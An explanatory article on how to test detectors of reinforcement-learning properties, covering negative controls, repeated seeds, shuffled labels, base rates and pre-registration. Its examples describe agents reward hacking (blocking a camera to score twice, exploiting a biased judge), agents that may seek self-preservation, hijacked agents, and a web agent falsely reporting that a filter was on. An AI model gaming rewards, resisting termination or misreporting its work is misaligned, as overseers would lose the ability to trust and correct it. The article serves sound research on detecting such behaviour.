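# Negative controls, repeated seeds and pre-registration in testing detectors for reinforcement learning

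## What does it mean to say that a detector works on reinforcement learning agents?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A detector is a procedure that takes the program's behaviour, internal activity or training logs and produces a score or an alarm for a stated property, such as having learned to cheat its scoring system. Researchers build detectors because the reward alone often fails to reveal such properties. They test whether a detector can be trusted using safeguards from experimental science: negative controls, which are cases where the detector should not raise an alarm; repeated training with different random numbers; and pre-registration, a dated record of the prediction and planned analysis, made before anyone sees the outcomes.

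### Agents, runs and seeds

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is whatever it interacts with. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes the interaction as a loop. At each time step the agent takes an action, and the environment then returns a numerical reward, moves to a new state and supplies a new observation. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted. In deep reinforcement learning, this usually means changing the weights of a neural network. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, and a trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards from one episode.

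A run is one complete training of an agent from its starting weights. The experimenter chooses the run's configuration, which consists of the task, the algorithm, the network and the settings. Much of the rest is random, such as the initial weights, the exploratory actions early in training and the order in which the algorithm revisits past experience. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices.

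Changing only the seed can produce a different agent because small differences compound during training. Different initial weights lead to different first actions, which produce different data, which make the weights diverge further. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tested the sources of randomness separately. Fully deterministic runs had identical learning curves. In every group with some randomness, the spread between runs grew during training, even when the graphics processor was the only source.

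The spread between runs with identical settings can be large enough to produce a statistically significant difference where no real one exists. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents with identical settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and divided them into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups differed with a p-value of 0.0016. A reader who did not know that both groups used the same algorithm would have concluded that one method beat the other.

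The agent's goal can vary too. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concerns agents that learn to reach a yellow, line-shaped object in a maze. During training, colour and shape point to the same object, so an agent earns the same reward whichever it follows. Changing the seed was enough to switch the agent's preference between them. Some agents learned unusual solutions that appeared in on the order of one in 500 agents.

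These are all effects of the training seed. An evaluation seed controls the randomness in the episodes used to test a finished agent, and a detector-fitting seed controls the randomness in building the detector. *Let's Play Again* (2019) examined how much a single trained agent's score varies. Testing one agent on even a thousand evaluation seeds doesn't show how much agents from different training seeds vary.

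### What detectors look for, and at what level

Detectors commonly have one of three targets.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, trained 64 agents on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, varying only the seed. By step 80,000, an automatic guard had stopped 31 of the runs because the training loss or the agent's estimates of future reward had exploded. To predict these training failures, their detector measures how fast the reward estimates grow up to step 15,000 and ranks the runs by how soon the guard will stop them.

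*Reward hacking* means earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on scores from a second model that acted as judge, and deliberately gave the judge a weakness, such as a bonus for self-praise. The biased score kept rising while the score without the bias stalled or fell. Their detector searches the training logs for the step at which this begins.

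In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent trained on levels with a coin at the far end still ran to the far end when the experimenters put the coin elsewhere. Its behaviour in training fitted two objectives equally well, reaching the coin and reaching the far end. Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, proposes a detector for a harder case of the same ambiguity, where a simulated agent may avoid termination as an end in itself or because survival helps it collect reward.

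These detectors also differ in what they score. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) had language models judge 5,021 individual responses and tool-use transcripts for reward hacking, so each response or trajectory got its own score. *hacktrace* (2026) covers detection while a model is still generating code, which is close to scoring single time steps.

| Level | What receives one score | Example |
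|---|---|---|
| Time step | One action or piece of output | Hacking during code generation (*hacktrace*) |
| Trajectory | One episode or response | Is this transcript a hack? (Quan and colleagues) |
| Checkpoint | The agent at one point in its training | Has hacking begun by this step? (Wang and colleagues) |
| Run | One complete training | Will the guard stop this run? (Bu and colleagues) |

Any claim about a detector has to include the level at which it applies, such as the time step or the trajectory, because error rates differ between levels. If a detector gives false alarms on 1% of time steps and its errors are independent, it will give at least one false alarm in about 87% of clean 200-step trajectories. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be many times 1%.

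Scoring a whole training run from its trajectories requires a rule for combining their scores. *SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled trajectories show it. This gives one onset step per run, which can differ between repeated runs of the same recipe.

The amount of evidence in a study also depends on the level. Suppose a detector separates 5,000 trajectories of one hacking agent from 5,000 trajectories of one honest agent. It may be detecting the hacking, or it may just as well be detecting a difference in movement or phrasing that comes from the agents' random seeds. For a claim about hacking agents in general, the 10,000 trajectories are a sample of only two training runs.

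### Thresholds, error rates and rare events

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of cases with the property on which the detector fires. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without the property on which it fires. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never lowers either. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, which is usually what the person receiving an alarm wants to know.

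AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation and 0 is perfect separation in the wrong direction. Bu and colleagues report 0.98 for Ant, a four-legged simulated robot on which the guard stopped 11 of 32 runs. Those runs form 231 pairs of one stopped and one surviving run, and an AUROC of 0.98 means that the detector ranked about 226 of them correctly.

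A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still raise many false alarms. Quan and colleagues used the language model GPT-5 Nano as a detector, and it reached an AUROC of 0.817. At the threshold of 0.5 that they applied to every model, however, it flagged 35% of the clean cases. Its scores were generally high, and a stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more hacks.

Neither AUROC nor the two error rates depend on how common the property is. Precision does. Take a detector with a detection rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.05, and give it 10,000 trajectories of which one in a hundred contains a hack:

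- Of the 100 hacks, it flags 90.
- Of the 9,900 clean trajectories, it flags 495.
- Of its 585 alarms, 90 are right, a precision of about 15%.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the general formula. With base rate *p*, detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The same detector has a precision of about 95% on a test set that is half hacks. Quan and colleagues built their benchmark with similar numbers of hacking and clean examples in each category. This is sensible for comparing detectors, but precision on the benchmark would overstate how precise a detector is when hacks are rare. The false alarm rate in the example would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half the alarms to be right at a base rate of 1%.

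*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows the effect on real detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2% of trajectories and a threshold set to catch 80% of them, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision also depended on the choice of negative cases. It was 0.117 against ordinary benign trajectories alone and 0.039 against hard negatives alone, which are cases that lack the property but are difficult to tell from those that have it. A false alarm rate therefore also means little unless the reader knows which clean cases were used to measure it.

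### When a good result counts as evidence

The base-rate example can also be worked in odds, and this form applies to whole studies as well as single alarms. A hack is 0.9/0.05 = 18 times as likely as a clean trajectory to raise an alarm. Multiplying the prior odds by this likelihood ratio gives the odds after an alarm. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, which is the same probability of 15%.

The likelihood ratio can also fall below one. *BenchShield* (2026) had a language model look for reward hacking with access to the task, the agent's trajectory and the outcome, but no record of how the reward was produced. The model flagged 35% of the hacks and 62.5% of the clean trajectories, so an alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of about 0.56 and should make a reader slightly less inclined to suspect a hack.

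Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, apply the same rule to methods and to published claims. They write about false positives that generative AI produces in science, but nothing in the arithmetic ties it to that subject. For a study that reports a good detector result, it reads:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(good result, if the detector measures the property) / P(good result, if it does not)

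Authors tend to report that the detector did well, which is evidence about the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the claim is true. Kamitani and Shirakawa put most of the evidential weight on the denominator, the probability of the same result if the claimed property is absent, because a result that would have looked just as good without the property cannot support the claim. In one of their illustrations, a genuine result looks convincing with probability 0.95 and a spurious one with probability 0.90. The ratio is 1.06, so a convincing look is almost no evidence that the result is genuine.

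For a detector of reinforcement learning properties, three rival explanations feed the denominator.

A **confound** is a feature that accompanies the property in the test cases and can trigger the detector by itself. Quan and colleagues point out one in their own measure: if one dataset supplies the easy positive cases and another the easy negative ones, a detector can get a high pooled AUROC partly by telling the datasets apart. They therefore also report the average AUROC within datasets, which for their top-scoring model is 0.943, compared with 0.962 pooled. A strong confound can make a good result about as likely as real detection would. Negative controls keep the suspected confound and remove the property, so a detector that relies on the confound is less likely to do well. Altman's detector reached an AUROC of 1.0 on its main comparison but still fired on 40% of one group of controls.

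A detector is most likely to succeed by chance when there are few runs. With two runs that have the property and two that don't, a score unrelated to the property will still rank both positive runs on top one time in six. With five runs of each kind, the probability of a perfect ranking by chance drops to 1 in 252. This probability depends on the number of independently trained runs, so collecting more trajectories from the same runs does not lower it.

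**Tuning** means choosing features, thresholds, exclusions or metrics after seeing the outcomes on which the detector is then scored. Suppose a worthless detector has a 5% chance of looking good in any one analysis. Over twenty independent analyses, the chance that it looks good at least once is 64%. If a working detector would look good 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio for a good-looking result drops from 18 to about 1.4. Variants of one analysis usually overlap, so the real inflation is smaller, but readers can't tell by how much unless they know how many variants the researchers tried. Pre-registration lowers the chance that a worthless detector looks good by committing researchers to one analysis in advance. It does not repair a study in which the test runs influenced the detector's design. Kamitani and Shirakawa prescribe independent data for that kind of leakage, which here means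 test runs that had no part in any choice about the detector.

The remedies cannot replace one another. A thousand new runs do not remove a confound that is present in every run, and a pre-registered test on four runs can still succeed by chance.

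## Which negative controls should leave the detector silent?

Negative controls come from laboratory science, where an experimenter repeats a procedure without its active ingredient and expects nothing to happen. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, applied the idea to epidemiology, where researchers often have to infer causes without assigning anyone to a treatment. Suppose vaccinated people die less often of influenza. Broken bones can serve as a negative control, because an influenza vaccine can't prevent them. If vaccinated people also break fewer bones, they were probably healthier or more careful to begin with.

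*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates the definition as two conditions. A control outcome must have no causal link with the exposure under study, and it must share the real outcome's bias structure, meaning the confounders and other errors that could produce a false association. Broken bones meet the second condition only if the habits that prevent falls also protect people from dying of influenza.

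For a detector, the first condition means that the property is absent, and the second excludes controls that are too easy. An empty log file contains no reward hacking, but a detector's silence on it doesn't rule out any rival explanation, because nothing in the file could have misled the detector. Most of the controls below change the case the detector reads. Others leave the cases alone and remove the information the detector is supposed to use.

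| Control | Rival explanation for a good result |
|---|---|
| Healthy runs | The detector responds to training progress in general |
| Same environment, exploit removed | It responds to the task |
| Agents that behave alike for a different reason | It responds to the behaviour, whatever the cause |
| Random policies and untrained networks | The signal comes from the environment, the architecture or the detector itself |
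| Shuffled labels, whole pipeline refitted | The fitting procedure finds a pattern in any labels |
| Random directions matched in covariance | Any typical direction in the network's activity would do as well |
| Replay in which nothing is changed | Repeated runs differ this much anyway |
| Timer or other trivial rule | A much simpler signal carries the same information |

### Changing the agent or its environment

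Healthy runs come from the same configuration as the bad ones and differ only in seed, like the 33 Walker2d runs that the guard had not stopped in the study by Bu and colleagues. Many quantities in a training log rise simply because the agent is learning, and a detector that tracks one of them will fire on healthy runs too. The share of healthy runs with an alarm is the run-level false alarm rate for that configuration. This rate can mislead if a "healthy" run just hasn't failed yet, since an alarm on it may be early rather than wrong. A run that fails early also leaves a shorter log, so a detector that reads whole logs can score well by measuring their length. To prevent this, experimenters should cut every log at the same step.

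If every hacking example comes from one environment and every honest example from another, the detector may have learned to recognise the environment. Experimenters can test for this by training agents in the same environment with the exploit removed. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid game that would suit this control. An agent scores by making a delivery while a camera watches, and an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. In the released reference results, ordinary reinforcement learning reaches a hacking rate of 91.5%. Experimenters could keep the board, the camera and the object that blocks it, but give no reward for the second delivery. If the detector flagged agents trained in this repaired game, it would be responding to something other than the exploit, such as the presence of a camera.

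However, agents in the repaired game earn less reward than the hackers did, so a detector that only measures total reward will stay silent on them and pass. The result also depends on which agent the experimenters place in the game. A hacking agent moved into the repaired game may keep blocking the camera, because its policy has not changed. A detector of successful hacks should stay silent on that agent, but a detector of the tendency to hack should flag it.

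A detector of hidden objectives, such as Altman's self-preservation detector, has to distinguish a behaviour from the reason for it. Experimenters can test this with pairs of agents trained on different rewards that favour the same behaviour. An alarm on the control agent, which is not meant to have the hidden objective, suggests that the detector responds only to the behaviour. However, the coin and maze experiments showed that the training reward does not determine which objective an agent learns, so the control may be mislabelled and have the objective that the experimenters meant to rule out. They therefore have to test the control in a situation where the two objectives lead to different actions.

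Random policies and untrained networks are controls that involve no learning. A random policy picks its actions by chance, and an untrained network has the real agent's architecture with its starting weights. Suppose a detector uses an agent's internal activity to predict whether the agent is about to use an exploit. If it does equally well on an untrained network that receives the same observations, the information is probably in the observations, where the exploit is visible, and the detector gives no evidence about what the agent has learned.

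A positive result can also come from the detector itself rather than from the agent's behaviour. Kamitani and Shirakawa discuss methods that use an image generator to reconstruct what a person saw from brain activity, and the generator can return a photorealistic picture even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing. A language model that judges transcripts could likewise write a plausible account of hacking for an agent that acts at random. For the pictures, they recommend a harder test, which uses the reconstruction to pick the true image out of 100 candidates. A genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one about 1%, a likelihood ratio of 90. They add that the test becomes easy again if the wrong candidates come from other categories, because brightness or category alone can then identify the true image. Random policies are weak controls for the same reason.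 They differ from a trained agent in skill, reward and almost everything else, so a detector can avoid flagging them merely by recognising incompetence.

### Shuffling the labels

The procedure for fitting a detector may be flexible enough to find a pattern whatever the labels are. The shuffled-label control measures how often that happens, and it doesn't require training another agent.

1. Write the whole pipeline as a program, from the first step that uses the labels to the final score. It includes any choice of features, time window, network layer, threshold or excluded runs.
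2. Reassign the labels at random among runs of the same configuration. All trajectories and checkpoints from one run receive the same label.
3. Run the whole pipeline again on the shuffled labels and record the score that the study would have reported.
4. Repeat this many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles that scored at least as well as the real labels, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. This is the p-value.

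Researchers have to move labels between whole runs because trajectories from one run resemble each other. If they shuffled the labels of single trajectories, every run would contain both labels. A detector that only recognises individual runs would then fail on the shuffled data, and its score on the real data would look impressive by comparison. Shuffling across tasks hides a similar fault. If hacking is common in one task, a detector that merely recognises that task will score just as well after a shuffle within tasks, which reveals the fault. A shuffle across tasks breaks the link between task and label, so the detector's score falls and the fault goes unnoticed.

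A control that shuffles the labels should repeat the search that produced the detector. Suppose researchers have ten runs, five hacking and five honest, and take 100 quantities from each training log, all unrelated to hacking. They compute an AUROC for each quantity and report the best. If they keep that detector and shuffle the labels only for the final score, the control leaves out the search through the 100 quantities.

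Ignoring ties, each quantity separates the classes perfectly under exactly one of the 252 possible labellings, which gives the 1 in 252 chance of a perfect ranking described earlier. If the 100 quantities are unrelated to one another, together they will separate the classes perfectly under about 83 different labellings, so the search returns a perfect AUROC for about 33% of the possible labellings.

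Shuffling the labels only at the last step tests just the quantity that won the search. That quantity matches the labels perfectly under one labelling in 252, so the shortcut gives a p-value of 0.004 when the correct value is about 0.33. The error grows if the researchers also use the data to decide whether high or low values should raise the alarm. Each quantity can then match two labellings perfectly, and the search finds a perfect match under about 55% of all labellings. A last-step shuffle with the direction already fixed still gives 0.004.

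Kamitani and Shirakawa define phantom evidence as the logarithm of the ratio between the evidence a reader perceives and the evidence actually present. Suppose a working detector would produce the perfect score 90% of the time. A reader who takes the chance of a fluke to be 1 in 252 would calculate a likelihood ratio of about 227, but accounting for the search reduces it to about 2.7. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend running the entire analysis, including the selection rule, on the negative control. Refitting the pipeline also accounts for any overlap between the quantities, because every shuffle contains the same overlap.

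Refitting on shuffled labels repeats only the steps that the program carries out. If the researchers chose a time window by looking at plots of the real data, the shuffled runs use the same window and the comparison is too favourable. Shuffling also does not remove confounds. If hacking runs also contain longer answers, shuffling breaks the labels' link to length as well as their link to hacking, so a detector of length will easily beat the shuffled labels. A good result against this control therefore shows that the detector picks up something connected with the labels, and the other controls are needed to narrow down what it is.

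### Random directions in the network's activity

Some detectors read a network's internal activity, which at any moment is a long list of numbers. A detector may measure a single direction, which is a weighted combination of those numbers. A network has many directions, and some affect its output regardless of what they represent.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested two controls for this problem. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, but its design carries over to detectors that read a model's internals. Language models answered multiple-choice questions after a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made the three main models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When the models then explained their answers, they seldom mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation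 behind the explanation still used the cue.

He fitted a direction that predicted which option the cue had named, erased the activity along it, and measured how far the start of the explanation shifted towards what it would have been under a different cue. He then repeated this with two kinds of control direction. One kind was drawn at random from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activity. The other came from the same fitting pipeline with the cue labels scrambled.

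The covariance-matched direction shows whether any direction of typical geometry would move the output. The scrambled direction shows whether the fitting pipeline would find an equally effective direction without information about the cue.

On Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction predicted the cue with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Erasing it had 0.28% of the effect of actually changing the cue, which is small but clearly above zero. This effect was larger than that of the covariance-matched random directions under all three seeds. However, the scrambled directions reproduced 61 to 76% of it, and the rule Eftekharizadeh had fixed in advance required the upper confidence limit of that share to be below 50%. The result therefore failed, though it would have passed with only the random directions as a control.

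Another test in the same study copied activity from the answering stage into the explaining stage. The output moved by 0.194 when the copied activity came from the right cue and by 0.189 when it came from a different cue, so almost none of the movement depended on the cue. For any detector that relies on an intervention having an effect, researchers need to measure the difference between the effects of the right and wrong content.

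Scrambled and random directions can both mislead, because directions of equal length can remove very different amounts of activity. On Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled directions removed about as much activity as the real one, so that comparison is fair in this respect. But scrambling also changed which pairs of options the fit compared, so Eftekharizadeh treats it as a stress test and does not claim that it isolates the cue. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, did satisfy his criterion when he replaced the activity along the direction instead of erasing it. However, the edit was roughly three times as large for the real direction as for the scrambled ones, and twelve times as large as for the random ones. He reported the pass together with this imbalance and did not change the criterion.

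### Replays in which nothing is changed

A detector may work by comparison, for example by checking whether an agent acts differently once experimenters remove its oversight. Repeated runs can differ even under the same conditions, so the natural control is a second run with nothing changed.

*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) builds this control into a benchmark that measures how robot policies cope when a block moves or a camera shifts mid-task. The null version replays the robot's recorded actions up to the point where the change would occur, changes nothing, and lets the policy continue. Of 293 such runs, 283 matched the original bit for bit and 290 kept the outcome of every instruction. The other three, about 1%, changed outcome even though nothing in the task had been changed. Each run had to replay its actions from the initial reset because restoring a saved simulator state moved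 things by up to a centimetre.

Much larger differences are possible. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that watches a robot arm and briefly takes over when it decides that an attempt is failing. On a task that involves hammering a block, 63.5% of attempts that had failed without help succeeded with it. As a placebo, they ran the unassisted policy again on the same seeds, and 43.2% of its failed attempts succeeded, so about two thirds of the apparent rescues would have happened anyway.

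The control has to be as free to vary as the real comparison. In this study, the seed fixed the scene but not the policy's random choice of actions. When Sheng and colleagues fixed those choices too, three repeats agreed on all 100 seeds they tried. A replay with everything fixed would therefore have given a noise estimate of zero, even though an intervention changes every later state and so allows the random choices to differ.

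A noise floor is itself an estimate, and *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when researchers measure it once. Xu, Yan and colleagues audited claims that a language model had improved by training on its own answers. One common statistic counts how many of the problems that the model never solved before training it solves at least once afterwards. They computed this statistic for a model that had not trained at all, evaluating it twice with 128 attempts at each problem. The model appeared to gain 7 of 25 problems, a rate of 0.28.

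All seven gains consisted of a single correct answer. Requiring two correct answers reduced the false gains in that comparison to 0 of 25, but it did not eliminate them in a larger set of comparisons. Every arm of the study had begun by evaluating the same untrained model, which gave the researchers eleven evaluations and 110 ordered pairs. Across those pairs, the stricter statistic had a false rate of 0.058 (95% interval 0.038 to 0.078). One of their self-training runs had scored 0.048, which would look like a small real gain if the false rate were assumed to be zero, but is consistent with the rate measured on the untrained model.

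Xu and colleagues also worked out how many repeated evaluations it takes to estimate the floor. With four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimate ranged from 0.022 to 0.098, depending on which four they used. They needed nine to keep it within 0.02 of the value from all eleven. The 110 pairs reuse the same eleven evaluations, so they hold much less information than 110 independent comparisons would. These figures come from one model and one set of 60 mathematics problems, so anyone testing a detector would have to work out the number of evaluations for their own setup.

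### A timer in place of the detector

The last control in the table replaces the detector with a much simpler rule that ignores the signal of interest. If this rule performs as well on the same cases, the detector's good performance is not evidence that the signal matters.

The robot study by Sheng and colleagues contains such a pair. Their monitor fires when the arm's motion collapses after a time threshold, while their timer fires at the threshold regardless of the motion. For each task, the threshold is 1.2 times the 75th percentile of the finishing times of successful training attempts, with a minimum of 100 steps.

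On 400 held-out seeds with no intervention, the monitor caught all 208 failures, with a 95% upper bound of 2% on the miss rate. It also fired on 18% of the successes, from 3% on one task to 37% on another. The monitor can fire only after the time threshold, so every attempt on which it fired was still running at that point. A timer with the same threshold would have fired on all of those attempts, including the 208 failures. The monitor's perfect detection rate is therefore no evidence that watching the arm helps.

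Unlike the timer, the monitor can stay silent during slow but successful attempts. In this study, that made little practical difference. On the hammering task, Sheng and colleagues combined each rule with a scripted retreat to an earlier arm position. The success rate rose by 14.9 percentage points with the monitor and by 15.3 with the timer. The full system, which combines the monitor with a learned correction, gained 13.5 points. The researchers detected no difference between the full system and the timer with retreat, but the results did not consistently meet their pre-set criterion for equivalence, so a difference of a few points remains possible.

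For detectors that read training logs, the equivalent of a timer is an alarm that goes off at a fixed training step, reward level or answer length. A detector that predicts when hacking begins should at least beat a rule that always predicts the typical step from earlier runs. The simple rule must be set as carefully as the detector, because a badly set timer is easy to beat. If the detector loses to a well-set timer, its alarms may still be correct, since a failing robot does run out of time, but the study has not shown that the more elaborate signal is needed.

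### When silence proves nothing

A detector can stay silent on a negative control because there were too few cases for an error to show. A detector with a 26% false alarm rate would raise no alarms in ten independent control runs about 5% of the time. Bots and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result and considering whether the control has enough statistical power to reveal a problem.

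A detector can also stay silent on a negative control because two errors cancel. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, point out that opposing biases can produce a near-null control result even when unmeasured confounding is present. For example, if a detector's score rises with answer length and falls as the language gets simpler, control agents that write long, simple answers would leave it silent, but both faults would remain and could show up in other agents.

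In other cases the control doesn't test the detector at all. Heath's study of Camera Dropbox illustrates this, although it concerns a method for preventing hacking, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), rather than a detector. In MONA, the agent plans only a short way ahead and learns from the approval of an overseer with more foresight. With a perfect overseer, the released reference results show no hacking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones and trained the agents for 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The best of these runs also showed no hacking, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time, so about 88% of episodes had neither.

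Heath attributes this to too little training and does not credit the learned overseer. An agent this weak would be a poor negative control for a hacking detector because it hardly ever completes a delivery, so a detector that mistakes competent play for hacking would have almost no chance to make that error. A suitable control agent earns high reward by honest means and comes close to the exploit without using it. The zero hacking rate should also be compared with the rate for an ordinary agent given the same small amount of training. If that agent doesn't hack either, the zero rate is not evidence that the overseer prevents hacking. A study also needs positive controls, because a detector that never fires would pass every control in this section.

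An alarm on a negative control does not necessarily mean that the detector is wrong. Penning de Vries and Groenwold explain that a biased control result does not necessarily imply confounding in the main comparison, since the control may have an error of its own. Similarly, a repaired environment may contain a second exploit that nobody noticed, in which case the alarm is correct. Researchers who suspect this should examine the flagged cases before drawing a conclusion. They should examine some silent cases just as carefully, so that they don't explain away only the inconvenient results.

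### Controls that go unreported

Researchers usually want their main test to succeed and their negative controls to stay silent, so they have a reason to leave out a control that fires. In *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023) looked for signs of this. In economics, a placebo test repeats the main analysis where researchers expect no effect, such as in a period before a policy began. If there is no effect, 5% of these tests should still be significant at the 5% level, and half of those should point in the same direction as the main result.

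Dreber and two other economists fixed their analysis in advance and collected the placebo tests from 377 papers published in 11 leading journals between 2009 and 2021. On average, 1.29% of a paper's tests were significant in the direction of the main result, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance. In either direction, 3.10% were significant, compared with an expected 5%. Some of the tested effects were surely not exactly zero, which should have pushed both figures above the chance level. Standard errors that were too large could explain part of the shortfall, but Dreber and colleagues interpret it as strong evidence that researchers underreport significant placebo tests. In at least 98.9% of the papers, the researchers concluded that their placebo tests supported the research design.

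The median paper reported eight placebo tests. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, about a third of papers should have at least one false alarm even if nothing is wrong. The same is true of detectors, so a literature in which every study reports eight controls and none ever triggers the detector would be less credible than one with occasional alarms.

Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for detector papers. Evidence from epidemiology suggests that papers omit explanations as well as results. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. In that review, 43.5% of the papers did not say which bias the control was meant to reveal, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether a control is demanding or trivial, such as an empty log file.

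A full report on a detector would start by listing every control the researchers ran, including any they abandoned and why. Each entry should name the rival explanation that the control addresses and describe what could have set off a false alarm. It should also give the number of alarms and independent runs, at the same threshold as in the main test, with an interval for the alarm rate. "The controls were negative" is not enough, because it could describe 0 alarms in 4 runs or 0 in 400. If the detector fired on a control, that result should appear next to the main score, because a reader who sees an AUROC of 0.98 in the abstract and a 40% alarm rate on controls in an appendix will probably remember only the AUROC.

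## How many independently trained runs are needed?

The earlier example of one hacking agent and one honest agent had 10,000 trajectories but only two runs. Trajectories from one run share the agent's weights and any quirks its seed produced, so another trajectory from the same run adds less information than one from a new run.

### Why more trajectories can't replace more runs

Survey statisticians measure the information lost through this kind of grouping with the design effect. Suppose researchers estimate an average, such as a false alarm rate, from several runs with *m* trajectories each. Let σ² be the variance of a single trajectory's result and ρ the correlation between two results from the same run. The sum of one run's results then has variance *m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ². If the results were independent, only the first term would remain. Dividing the full variance by that term gives

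design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the total number of episodes by the design effect gives the number of independent episodes that would carry the same information. For 5 runs of 100 episodes with a within-run correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 30.7, so the 500 episodes carry about as much information as 16 independent ones.

Collecting more episodes from the same five runs barely helps. At 1,000 episodes per run, the 5,000 episodes are equivalent to 16.6 independent ones, and adding more episodes can't raise that figure above 5/0.3, or 16.7. Fifty runs of ten episodes each, also 500 episodes in total, are equivalent to about 135 independent episodes.

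The result depends heavily on the correlation ρ. At ρ = 0.01, the original 500 episodes would be equivalent to about 250 independent ones. Researchers can estimate ρ only by comparing several runs, so a study with one run can't show that its trajectories are nearly independent.

The formula applies to averages, with the same number of trajectories from each run. Comparisons within a run can be more efficient. If every agent produces both hacked and clean trajectories, researchers can compare the detector's scores on the two kinds for each agent, which cancels any quirk that appears in both. This doesn't work for a property of the whole agent, such as a hidden objective, because every trajectory from a run then has the same label.

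### What each kind of repetition can support

In a paper, "five seeds" may mean five training runs, five evaluations of one agent, five fits of the detector or five readings by a language-model judge, and these support different claims.

| What researchers repeat | What varies | What the repeats can support |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The agent | A claim about agents trained in this configuration |
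| Evaluation | The episodes | A precise score or label for one agent |
| Detector fitting | The detector's random choices | A claim that the fit is stable on these runs |
| Judging | The judge's reading of the same transcript | A claim that the judge's verdicts are consistent |

If researchers fit a detector ten times on the same four runs, all ten versions have learned from the same four agents, so their agreement is not evidence that the detector will work on a fifth. Likewise, a judge that gives the same verdict on a transcript ten times may be repeating the same mistake.

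In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) measured several of these sources of variation together. They trained Holo3, a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots, to correct specific errors. On a copy of the job site Indeed, for example, the agent never clicked the remote-jobs filter and wrongly reported that it was already on. For each of three errors, they combined three separately collected batches of training data with eight training seeds, then evaluated the resulting agents repeatedly.

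Evaluating the same agent again gave the same result, so evaluation contributed almost nothing to the spread. The training seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance. On the Indeed error, the hardest of the three, the choice of data batch accounted for 48%. About a third was variation between runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained.

Five runs that differ only in seed can therefore miss much of the variation that another team would meet if it collected its own data. Sahu and Pandey also drew subsamples from one batch instead of collecting new batches. This reduced the standard deviation on the Indeed error from 0.36 to 0.18. It also hid the failures, since none of the 24 runs on subsamples had a success rate below 0.10, compared with three of ten runs on fresh batches.

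Their near-zero evaluation variance applies to single decisions by a fixed agent. When they tested whole tasks, one configuration succeeded on 5 of 5 attempts and then on 0 of 5, because the server reloaded the model before each attempt. Repeating the evaluation exposed this problem, which more training seeds might have hidden among the other variation.

A main judge and three other language models decided whether each of 16 screenshots showed a completed task. Only two did, so a model that always answered "incomplete" would have agreed with the main judge on 14. The other three judges each agreed with it on at least 14, and the smallest, which missed both completed tasks, agreed on exactly 14.

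Reinforcement learning runs that start from the same pretrained language model share everything it learned beforehand. Ten such runs can show how a training recipe behaves on that model, but not how the results would vary across pretrained models.

### What a handful of runs can show

Even a perfect result from a few runs leaves a lot open. One limit comes from the permutation test, the shuffled-label comparison described earlier.

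With three runs that have the property and three that don't, there are 20 ways to choose which three to label positive. If the detector separates the real groups perfectly, only the real labelling and its reverse give such a large difference between the groups, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Even a perfect detector therefore can't reach the usual 0.05 level with three runs per group. The smallest possible p-value is 0.029 with four runs per group and 0.008 with five.

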